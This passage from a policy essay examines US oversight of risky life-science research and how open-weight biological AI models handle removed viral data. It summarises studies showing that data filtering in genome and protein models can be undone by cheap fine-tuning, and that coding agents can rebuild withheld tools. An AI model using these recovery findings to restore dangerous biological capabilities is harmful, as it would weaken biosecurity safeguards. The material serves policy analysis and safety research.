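The list closely resembles the National Academies' list from 2004 and, even more closely, the one in the 2012 policy. But the earlier lists were used to decide which experiments to review, whereas this one can be used to deny federal funding altogether. It also applies to any biological agent, instead of the 15 covered by the 2012 policy, although purely computational work is mostly exempt. The government would now refuse to fund a project like the 1918 reconstruction, which the journals approved in 2005.

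A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers projects that might lead to one of these outcomes. The government can still fund them, but only after a review meant to keep them from falling into the first category. Suppose a university laboratory wants to study how a virus adapts to a new host. The lead scientist must first state in writing whether the project could fall into either category. If it could, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of risks and benefits and submit it with the proposal. If the agency is interested, the scientist and committee then prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, which go to a new independent review body serving all federal funders.

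This body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 for an expedited review. The funding agency makes the final decision. The body is only partly independent, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials will sit on it alongside outside experts. However, members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their projects raised no concern. This power is useful because the process otherwise begins only if a scientist admits there may be a problem.

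If the work changes unexpectedly and may now meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. An individual's violation may count against the whole institution. New awards will also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. The law on defrauding the government uses the same language, so a false statement about compliance could also lead to a fraud claim.

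The passage on journals is much weaker. It suggests that journals consider setting up review procedures, and that editors "could consider subjecting the manuscript to more stringent review." Journals face no penalty for ignoring this advice. The U.S. Government has more influence over publication through grants, because a project's risk plan can include telling publishers about the work before submitting a manuscript and managing how information is shared. Scientists agree to those conditions when they accept the money. The policy does not change the export rules.

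Much of this system may not be operating yet. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) gives the release date as 28 July, but the policy itself is dated 20 July. Counting from 20 July, funding agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. The November deadline matches CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, which reported that implementation would come in mid-November. But the policy separately gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, for their implementation guidance and the new award terms, and gives institutions the same period to set up their committees.

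In the meantime, the 2025 suspension continues. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension will end once agencies have issued guidance and the review mechanisms exist. NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged projects as paused in September, and no working review body seems to have been publicly announced by early December. As far as is publicly known, therefore, no one can yet clear the paused projects.

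### How much journal review has caught

Journals have used their gate very little. Rappert collected figures from two publishers and from the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research:

| Reviewer | Period | Submissions | Flagged | Refused over possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After the 2003 statement | 16,000 (a sample) | 3 | Not reported |
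| Nature Publishing Group, biology | 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, grant applications | To the end of 2006 | Not reported | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, grant applications | 2009 to early 2014 | Not reported | 2 | 0 |

Nature's editors flagged about one submission in 2,600, and the microbiology society sent about one in 5,300 for extra security review. The society's rate was lower even though its journals specialise in microbes and so probably receive a larger share of dual-use papers. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, since identifying a paper as dual-use is easier than sending it to extra reviewers. Even so, the number of flagged papers seems to depend a good deal on how a journal looks for them.

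Many life-science journals weren't checking papers for dual-use risks. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 randomly chosen journals in the field. Of the 155 that replied, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use papers and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Editors at the journals that didn't reply may well have been even less interested in the issue.

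The more careful publishers combine several methods. *Biorisk Management Case Study* describes how the microbiology society screens manuscripts for worrying phrases and the names of listed agents, has people check them against a set of questions, and sends difficult cases to its own experts. *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* ask authors to flag their own work if it may be a concern, and may consult security experts, according to Science Editor. Screening for names works best on papers about known threats. For an unexpected result with an unlisted microbe, like the mousepox finding, an author or referee has to notice the concern.

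Even when reviewers notice a problem, they nearly always decide to publish. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over papers on the 1918 virus, the bird flus H5N1 and H7N1, and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. All of the papers were eventually published. Editors usually ask the authors for more about their safety precautions and often print an editorial on the value of the research. These additions may reassure readers, but they don't make the findings harder to misuse.

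The botulinum toxin papers that the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published without a genetic sequence are an exception. According to a statement to a National Academies committee, the authors agreed to the omission before publication. Rappert adds that they had already consulted several federal agencies and made the decision themselves. The omission required no special legal power because nobody resisted it. This suggests that journals can help a cautious author withhold something, which is easier than stopping an author who wants to publish everything.

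The figures don't show how many dangerous papers got through. Very few submissions may be dangerous, and the statement to the National Academies committee predicts that high-risk manuscripts will remain relatively rare. Rappert is more suspicious, because the US government spent billions more on biodefence after 2001, which often involves the kind of work in question, and reviewers still found almost nothing. The mousepox scientists have said that earlier studies, and later work of their own, also pointed to ways of making viruses deadlier but drew little attention.

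There is also some evidence that scientists restrain themselves without formal review. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science with an interest in the life sciences, nearly one in six said they had changed their research because they feared that terrorists might use it. Some had decided against a project, and others had changed their collaborators or how they communicated the results. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and people who worry about misuse were probably more willing to respond, so the true share could be much lower. Even if it were a small fraction of the reported share, these scientists would still outnumber the handful of cases that journals have flagged.

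I think the best explanation for the lopsided decisions is that reviewers have no good way to weigh the two sides.

To estimate the risk, reviewers would have to know how likely an unknown person is to use the finding, for an unknown purpose, at an unknown time. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, call this assessment probably the most complicated part of the 2012 policy and note how little attention it had received. The benefits are uncertain too, but Rappert observes that reviewers tend to take them for granted while expecting someone to prove the risks, a standard under which almost everything passes.

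### Objections to the current system

The oldest complaint is that review comes too late. By the time an editor sees a manuscript, the researchers have made the organism and often presented the result at conferences, and their careers depend on publishing it. The 2026 policy moves the main decision to the grant application, which should help with projects whose purpose is plainly risky. It can do less about unexpected results, which the duty to stop and report within 24 hours is meant to cover. That duty relies on scientists recognising a danger, and Rappert cites many studies in which few scientists were aware that others could misuse their work.

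Others object that the rules are too vague. A list of 15 agents is easy to apply, but a scientist can do something dangerous with an agent that isn't on it. The new policy closes this gap by covering every agent, but much then depends on whether a project "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Guidance with worked examples could narrow that range considerably. Without it, two agencies might well treat the same experiment differently.

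Vague rules with heavy penalties can also discourage useful research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warns that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. The government replies that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and that emergencies and national security can justify a faster review.

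The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that the suspension stopped 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the halted work was on antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen. The suspension looks like a real setback for research, and it had lasted more than a year by September 2026. These projects are weaker evidence against the permanent system than against the suspension, because the new review body might clear many of them once it starts work.

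Privately funded research remains the largest gap. The government enforces its policy by threatening to withdraw funding, which has little effect on companies that receive none. The policy does reach some private projects, because universities with federal life-science funding must report risky work that other sponsors pay for. It only "strongly encourages" everyone else to adopt similar checks, and warns that failing to do so may affect their chances of federal funding later. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would take legislation, and leaves the options to a working group. When the executive order came out in 2025, Lipsitch welcomed the effort to include private research but worried about how the administration would carry out the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

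In March 2025, Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would write the review into law. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency. The president would appoint its nine members, including five scientists and two national security experts from outside government. The reviewers would be separate from the agencies that want to fund the work, and a later president could not abolish the board without Congress.

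The bill also offers a compromise on scope. It lists particular pathogens and kinds of experiment, so scientists would know which work it covers, and it lets the board add to both lists by majority vote. But the board would review only proposed federal funding, so privately funded research would still fall outside its review. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

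## Biological AI models and the rules for computational research

The July 2026 policy largely exempts in silico research, meaning biological research done entirely by computation. Researchers now train AI models on proteins and genomes, publish the weights and test whether further training can restore abilities that the developers tried to leave out. Computational biology is therefore the field where the rules for dual-use biology already bear on elicitation methods for AI.

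### What protein and genome models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters, and a model can learn from millions of these strings much as a chatbot's model learns from text. ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, was trained to guess hidden letters in each string from the rest. To guess well, a model has to learn patterns, such as which positions can change without damaging the protein and which parts of the chain touch after it folds. Biologists can then use its guesses to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, which helps them design enzymes and medicines.

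Genome models work on DNA, which has four letters. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, predicts the next letter from the ones before it. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that its training data contained 9 trillion letters from all domains of life. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes tests of an earlier Evo model, including an "autocomplete" task in which the model had to complete a common bacterial gene from part of its sequence.

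These models are small compared with chatbots. The largest Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and many protein models have fewer than one billion. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that developers mostly train them on biological data alone, which makes them easier to train, share and modify, and that developers typically release the weights. Biologists want the weights so they can adapt a model to the organism or protein they study. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the institute's chief technology officer, Dave Burke, compares Evo 2 to the core of an operating system, on which others can build applications.

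The hardware needed to modify the largest language models is therefore much less of an obstacle for biological models. Refusals are also less useful, because Evo 2 receives a sequence rather than a request, and the sequence doesn't show what the user plans to do with the output. That leaves data filtering as the main safeguard for open-weight biological models.

### What Evo 2's developers left out

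The Evo 2 team excluded from the model's training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect only bacteria. The team wanted to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions of human viral sequences and its performance on related tasks. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* adds that the model produced only random output when the researchers prompted it for the excluded viruses.

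No regulator required this, and other developers have chosen differently. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and anything from the US government's list of especially dangerous agents and toxins. The public server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, rejects certain viral proteins, but this restriction works only because the company runs the server. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses and judges the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect people. That judgment may well be right, but in each case the people who wanted to release the model also decided how dangerous it was.

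Filtering has a price too. A model that knows little about human viruses is less useful for designing vaccines against them.

### Two attempts to restore the missing ability

In autumn 2025, two teams fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers had excluded. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether the fine-tuned model could make a misuse-relevant prediction about a virus absent from all of its training data. The score was the probability of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model did no better than guessing, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, and an existing tool built for the task scored 0.8.

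That is a weak recovery. On a simpler test, predicting the sequences of 12 unseen viruses, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could process at once, so they may have underestimated what someone with more computing power could recover.

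Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured how well the model's ranking of the effects of mutations in viral proteins correlated with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an ESM-2 model whose developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data. The fine-tuning took about 29 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which would cost roughly $115 at $4 an hour.

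Wei and colleagues got almost the same score, 0.159, without fine-tuning the model. They fitted a simple formula to its activations, using a small set of mutations with known effects, and applied it to the other mutations. They conclude that the knowledge was already in the model despite the filter, which would make it a latent capability in the strict sense. But in their control experiment, the same procedure scored about 0.10 on a general-purpose Llama model with no special training on DNA. So perhaps two thirds of the result came from the labelled examples and from patterns that any large model might pick up.

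Both teams found that some ability returned, but not much. Wei and colleagues state that the correlations remain modest and that the model's current abilities cannot easily be exploited for malicious purposes. Neither team could measure how much of the ability lost to filtering had returned, because nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 on unfiltered data for comparison.

### The October 2026 study of protein models

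Researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions made that comparison for proteins in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). They trained filtered and unfiltered models from scratch, using the ESM-2 design at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same number of tokens, about 315 billion. The broadest of their four filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

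The filters made the model worse at predicting viral proteins, with little effect on other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the model's error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats (a unit of prediction error) and changed its error on other proteins by no more than 0.006 nats. The narrowest raised the error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats, about two thirds as much, while removing 1/42 as much data.

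Filtering also mattered more in larger models. From the smallest model size to the largest, correlation with laboratory results on viral mutations rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in models trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, both groups improved by about 0.23. A developer who filters out viral proteins therefore loses most of the benefit of a larger model for viruses but keeps nearly all of it for other work.

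The effect of filtering varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for more than three quarters of the loss in predicting sequences, and it was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse. The unfiltered models were also best at that family. Filtering can't remove an ability that a model would hardly have had anyway, so the results may understate its effect on a model that is better at viruses than ESM-2.

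Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They give a dollar cost for the largest model. The other figures below come from applying the same rates to the computing they report.

| Model size (parameters) | Cost of restoring sequence prediction |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
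| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the number used in each model's original training. Recovering mutation predictions took fewer. The fine-tuned models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the loss was small compared with the gain.

The cost of restoring a model rises with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Between the two largest models tested, the cost grew by a factor of three to six. Each token of training costs about four times as much in the larger model, which could explain the whole increase. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model as large as the biggest Evo 2 would still cost only about $1,000. This projection could be too low, because costs rose faster than size between the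 smaller models.

The researchers trained each model only once, used only one design, and did shorter training runs than those for the original ESM-2. They also measured how well the models handle viral proteins, and no benchmark converts that into the ability to cause harm. So the study is good evidence that this safeguard takes little compute to undo, but weak evidence about how much danger follows.

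### Why the data matters more than the computing

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered language models resisted retraining far longer than models with other safeguards. This seems to conflict with the protein results, but the retraining costs are similar. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's retraining runs would cost about $50. Almost anyone could afford the computing in both cases, so access to data matters more. Suitable text about a dangerous subject may be hard to assemble, but most of the relevant protein sequences are in public databases that biologists around the world rely on.

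Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues therefore propose controls on the data. Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* describes their plan for tiers of access, like the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The strictest limits would apply to data that could teach a model to make viruses more harmful or harder to treat.

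Such controls would do little if models could infer the missing biology from what remained public. Allison Berke of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, tells Pappas that nobody knows whether a model would need data on a particular virus or could extrapolate from others. The protein study offers a partial answer. When Maiwald and colleagues removed data on only some viral families, the models got worse mainly on those families, which suggests that they hadn't generalised much from one family to another.

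Other results are less encouraging. Wei and colleagues found that retraining on some viruses carried over to close relatives, so a rule that covered only individual species would leave gaps. Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which no filter would have removed. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations on one set of tests, and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind, but a user who wants an ability cares how well the model performs, not how it compares with the unfiltered one.

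Controls on data probably have the best chance of working for measurements that nobody has published yet, because sequences that have been public for decades are on too many computers to recall.

### What American rules require of computational work

The US Government's combined policy of May 2024, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, dealt with in silico models and computational approaches under "voluntary guidance". It was due to take effect in May 2025, but the executive order of that month rescinded it. Officials had begun to consider a more specific approach in October 2024, when the Federal Register's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* asked the public how to handle models that might help someone design more harmful pathogens or evade biosecurity measures.

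A national security memorandum went further. According to the Center for Health Security (2024), it directed the National Science Foundation to bring research institutions and publishers together within 180 days. They were to develop voluntary standards for publishing computational biological models, data sets and "approaches" that others could use to cause harm. "Approaches" would include methods, so this plan came unusually close to publication review for the kind of work that Black, Wei and Maiwald later did. The July 2026 policy doesn't mention it.

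That policy instead applies when scientists propose to create or modify a dangerous agent in the laboratory, even if the idea came from a computer. Work done only on a computer is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern", and the exemption explicitly includes using software "to design novel forms of biological agents".

Suppose a federally funded group at an American university retrains a filtered genome model on the excluded viruses, uses it to design a new virus, and puts the weights and the design online. The ban covers none of these steps. If the group then asks for money to build the virus, the request needs a review and may well be refused. By then a laboratory abroad, or a private one with no federal funding, could have downloaded the weights and the design.

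"Not prohibited" could still allow a requirement for review, but that seems unlikely because the reviewed category consists of research "with a biological agent", which the policy defines as an organism, a toxin or one of their components. However, the policy lists an information hazard among the serious consequences that scientists should consider. It also directs institutions with federal life-science funding to avoid releasing information that compromises national security or the safety of research. An agency could read that instruction as covering a dangerous model, but the policy has no test for deciding which models qualify.

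The exception for entities of concern covers research in countries that the government lists, and research outside the United States by listed institutions or people. The government will therefore not fund a modelling project in a listed country, but it can fund the same project in Boston. If that project publishes its weights, anyone in the listed country can download them.

The exemption has a reasonable defence. A computer file cannot infect anyone, and someone still has to make the agent, which takes materials, equipment and skill. Most biological modelling is harmless, and a rule broad enough to cover the dangerous part could burden thousands of ordinary projects. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, tells Pappas that policymakers worry about slowing useful research. But the defence depends on a reviewer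 seeing the later laboratory work, and the policy has little control over privately funded or foreign laboratories.

On AI, the policy commits the White House science office only to convening a group of agencies to "monitor advancements". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group as a new oversight body that will review how researchers use the technology. The policy's text is weaker than that description, since it gives the group no deadline, no power to stop a project and no duty to publish what it finds.

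### What researchers have kept back

Because the rules require so little of them, researchers have decided for themselves what to disclose. In an early case from chemistry, cited by Wei and colleagues, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported in 2022 that AI software for designing medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. They chose to describe the experiment in general terms and not to publish the molecules. This kept the molecules private but couldn't do much to conceal the idea, because the paper was meant to warn people that ordinary drug-design software could be misused in this way.

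A 2025 study by Microsoft and several partners found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed some toxic proteins that AI had redesigned. Pappas reports that software patches to reduce the weakness followed quickly. The team published its main findings and placed the sensitive data and code with IBBIS, which considers requests for access.

This is managed access, which American officials wanted for the bird flu papers in 2012 but could not set up in time. It was easier in 2025 because an organisation was ready to handle requests, and the makers of screening software, who most needed the details, were few and easy to identify. They could also fix much of the problem, as a company can with a hosted AI model. No leak of the restricted material seems to have become public, although outsiders would struggle to know whether an approved applicant had passed it on.

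The first AI-made viruses, described online in September 2025 and in *Science* in August 2026, are working viruses that infect only the bacterium *E. coli*. Their designers relied on a restriction built into the genome model they used, which had not been trained on viruses of plants or animals. But the model's developers had already released it openly, so nobody controls who uses it, and Pappas notes that others have since fine-tuned it for different tasks. Those tasks may be harmless, but the tests on Evo 2 suggest that anyone with suitable data could undo this kind of exclusion.

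The teams that tested these exclusions faced a similar choice and disagreed. Black and colleagues removed details from their methods section and share their code only on reasonable request, so they decide who gets it. Wei and colleagues had put their testing framework online a month earlier, arguing that publication would not add to the threat because the data and software were already public. Both positions are defensible, but Black and colleagues' caution could achieve little after another team had published a similar test of the same model.

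Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their main conclusion could be an information hazard. They withheld the weights, the data sets and the fine-tuning code, but published the paper because they thought developers needed to know that filtering alone was not enough. However, they state that the paper and its appendix contain all the information needed to reproduce the results. Withholding these materials therefore helps only if they are difficult to rebuild.

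### Rebuilding a tool from its description

In the same month, AISI and the non-profit SecureBio measured how difficult that is. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked AI coding agents to rebuild one function of each of three biological tools. Each agent had the original training data, one graphics processor, 12 hours and no internet connection. In some attempts the agent also had the full paper describing the tool, and in others it had only the abstract. The table gives average performance over three attempts as a percentage of the original tool's score.

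| Tool | Agent | Abstract only | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design (code never released) | Claude Opus 5 | 101.6 | 100.7 |
| Molecule design (code never released) | Kimi K3 | 100.7 | 99.2 |
| Protein sequence design | Claude Opus 5 | 101.0 | 109.5 |
| Protein sequence design | Kimi K3 | 87.1 | 92.0 |
| Protein structure generation | Claude Opus 5 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| Protein structure generation | Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 |

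An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average. Withholding the code and most of the paper made very little difference for the two simpler tools. A score above 100 doesn't mean that an agent built a better tool, because the agent could focus on one measure that the original developers had balanced against others. The agents may also have memorized the two tools whose code is public, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence of this. Memorization is less likely to explain the results for the molecule-design tool, whose code has never been public, but that task was also the easiest.

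The most complex tool held up much better. Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared to match it but had only returned known protein structures. Claude Opus 5's best attempts reached about 60% and produced an unnaturally narrow range of shapes.

The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that rebuilding tools this way could undermine restrictions on who may use them. Hosted models can refuse to do this work, as Claude Fable 5 did, but that gives limited protection because Kimi K3, an open-weight model, came close to the original on two of the three tools.

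Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned that withholding code and weights hinders the least capable attackers. Coding agents weaken that argument for simple tools, since a person who couldn't have written the code can now have an agent write it for a few dozen dollars. But Muthupandiyan and colleagues gave every agent the training data, so their results aren't evidence against withholding data that isn't already public.

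## Whether publication review could work for AI methods

In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), two researchers at the French research centre CEA-Saclay, proposed applying biology's category of dual-use research of concern to generative AI, the systems that produce text and images. They took the seven kinds of outcome that the American biosecurity board used to identify risky biology and rewrote them for language models. In their version, models that outpace countermeasures such as fact-checking replace work that weakens immunity, and falling costs that let more people misuse a model replace changes to the hosts an agent can infect.

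These categories describe language models in general, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on such models can count as dual-use research of concern. A reviewer couldn't use the categories to sort papers, because they would cover both a better translation system and a cheap way to restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out. Grinbaum and Adomaitis's recommendations are also mostly about models: tests for abuse, outside testers, better training data and hidden marks in machine-written text. None involves reviewing papers before publication. A category for elicitation methods would have to be much narrower, such as work that cheaply restores a dangerous ability missing from a released model.

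In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on language technology about how they already deal with misuse, and got 48 complete responses. Of these respondents, 77% said that dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Almost a third took no steps to prevent misuse, and only 37.5% felt positive about the support their institution gave them. One respondent objected to the whole idea, writing "Please don't ruin science." People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the field as a whole may do less to prevent it.

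Kaffee and colleagues turned the answers into eight questions that a conference could add to its forms. Five are about the intended use of the work and whether others could use it for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The other three cover whether the authors sought help in limiting misuse, had ethics training and got approval from an ethics board. The questions are quick to answer and could make an author stop and think. But they leave out what matters most for an elicitation method, such as how much it costs to use and whether it works on models already released. Kaffee and colleagues call checklists a starting point, and this one leaves the decision with the authors.

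### Five conditions that help biology

American review of risky biology is enforced mainly through grants. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that this wouldn't work for large language models, whose developers rely mainly on private money. Public funders have more influence over the universities and institutes that develop many elicitation methods, but the work is often so cheap that losing a grant wouldn't prevent it. A student could pay for some of the retraining runs described in earlier sections. A government could copy the 2026 biology policy and require any university that receives public funding to report risky work funded from other sources. That would cover academics but not companies or people working alone.

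Misusing biology research also takes scarce materials and hands-on skill. Someone who reads about a modified virus still needs the virus, a suitable laboratory and practice in techniques that are hard to learn from a paper. An elicitation method, by contrast, can be a program that works the same way for everyone who downloads it, though some methods need unpublished data or the hardware to alter a very large model. If the ability is biological, the user still has to do the laboratory work before anyone comes to harm, but hacking has no such step.

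The number of people able to develop a method matters because any one of them can publish it, even if everyone else agrees not to. About 40 flu researchers agreed to the voluntary pause in 2012, and it held for a year. Suppose each research group has a 1% chance of publishing a dangerous method, regardless of what the others do. With 40 groups, the chance that at least one publishes is about 33%. With 400, it is about 98%. Nobody has counted the groups that could develop a new elicitation method, but there are probably many more than 40, since AI researchers submit tens of thousands of papers a year to the field's largest conferences.

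Publication is also much faster in AI. The two bird flu papers came out about six months after the advisory board's first vote, and in that time an open-weight model can catch up with the best hosted one. Many AI researchers post their papers online before a conference has reviewed them. A committee that meets every few months would often be discussing methods that readers had already tried.

Finally, a finding in biology is easier to contain. Researchers can't recall a published sequence or a published AI method, but the modified organism stays in a few laboratories, where inspectors can count the samples. An AI project produces only files, so anyone who gets the paper, the code and the altered weights has everything the original researchers had.

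Biology has the advantage in all five respects, yet its journals have refused almost nothing, so AI conferences are unlikely to achieve more by copying them. Review is more likely to work for a method that needs rare data or weeks of computation on many processors, because fewer people could reproduce it and a funder might hear of the project before it was finished.

### Where someone could stop a method

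A method usually passes through several organisations before it becomes public. They see different parts of it, and authors can bypass all of them.

| Gate | What reviewers can see | What they can stop | How authors can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's laboratory | The plan, the experiments and the drafts | The project, or the release of any part of it | Work alone or change employer |
| Conference | The finished paper and sometimes the code | Presentation and formal publication | Post the paper online or submit it elsewhere |
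| Preprint server | The paper, just before it goes online | Posting on that server | Use another server or a personal website |
| Code host | The program, usually after upload | Downloads from that site | Use another site or send the files directly |
| Model host | The altered weights, usually after upload | Downloads from that site | Use another site or a file-sharing network |

Only the author's laboratory can review the work before it is done. University ethics boards mostly consider harm to the people who take part in a study, so they may never review an experiment on a downloaded model. Kaffee and colleagues describe an attempt to change this, in which a board examined the wider social risks of research proposals. The board's comments influenced the proposals, which is more than most ethics statements written after the work can achieve.

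Laboratories have also done most of the withholding so far. The teams that retrained filtered biological models made their own decisions to withhold code, data or details of their methods. But authors who judge their own work stand to gain from publishing it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite a similar disagreement in bioethics, where some writers think self-regulation works if scientists take part in good faith, and others doubt that scientists are competent to judge security risks.

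Conferences have more formal rules. The code of ethics at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors to release high-risk models with safeguards and to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure when they expose a security flaw. It also asks them to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. An author with a dangerous elicitation method can't easily provide that information and also prevent misuse. The biology editors faced the same conflict in 2003. Following the owner's disclosure procedure also achieves less when the owner has released the model's weights, because the owner can't fix copies that other people hold.

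At NeurIPS, a paper goes to ethics reviewers mainly when someone on the programme committee flags it. Ethics reviewers advise on risks and suggest changes, but only the main reviewers and chairs decide what to accept (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference rarely rejects papers on ethical grounds, and in past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. This system depends on someone noticing a problem, and a reviewer who is checking the mathematics of a steering method tested only on school arithmetic has little reason to flag it.

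The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading conference on computer security, required papers for its 2026 meeting to include a full appendix on ethics. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the 2027 meeting strongly encourages a discussion of ethics but no longer requires one. Reviewers must still consider the ethics of each submission and may reject a paper on those grounds.

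USENIX's rules on code are more useful for elicitation methods. It expects authors to publish their code and data on acceptance, but makes an exception for "adversarial risk". Authors can show such material to reviewers in confidence and mark it as not for release, so reviewers can check the work without the code becoming public. Authors can also request an embargo, which could delay publication of papers accepted in the first round by up to seven months, until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027. But they may post a preprint at any time during review, so the embargo keeps a method private only if they choose to wait.

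Delaying a paper would do the most good when it reaches a preprint server, but these servers aren't set up to judge papers. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv has long been the main channel for papers in computer science and related fields before peer review. The Next Web reports that it receives thousands of submissions a month and relies on volunteer moderators. Its stated mission is to share research "quickly and freely", which one expert quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) contrasts with checking the quality of research.

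In 2026, arXiv began suspending authors for a year if their papers contained unchecked AI text. The rule applies only when the evidence is unmistakable, such as references to papers that don't exist, and a section chair has to confirm each suspension. Experts still doubt that arXiv can enforce it at scale. Judging whether a new method could restore a dangerous ability is far harder than spotting an invented reference.

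A server could still use cruder controls. The biology server bioRxiv already screens papers for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk, though it can rely on lists of known pathogens for the easy cases. SocArXiv, a social science server, turned away papers about AI models for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve the moderators and encourage authors to distribute their work by other means. A server can therefore stop accepting papers on a whole subject quickly, but authors can post them elsewhere the next day.

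Code hosts have already faced this question with code for ordinary software attacks. In March 2021 GitHub, the largest code host, removed a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's email servers, which criminals were already attacking. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then rewrote its rules to explicitly allow dual-use security research, but kept the right to restrict material that supports ongoing attacks. Under a similar rule, the code for an elicitation method would normally stay up, because nobody could point to a particular attack it supported when it was published.

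### How many altered models circulate

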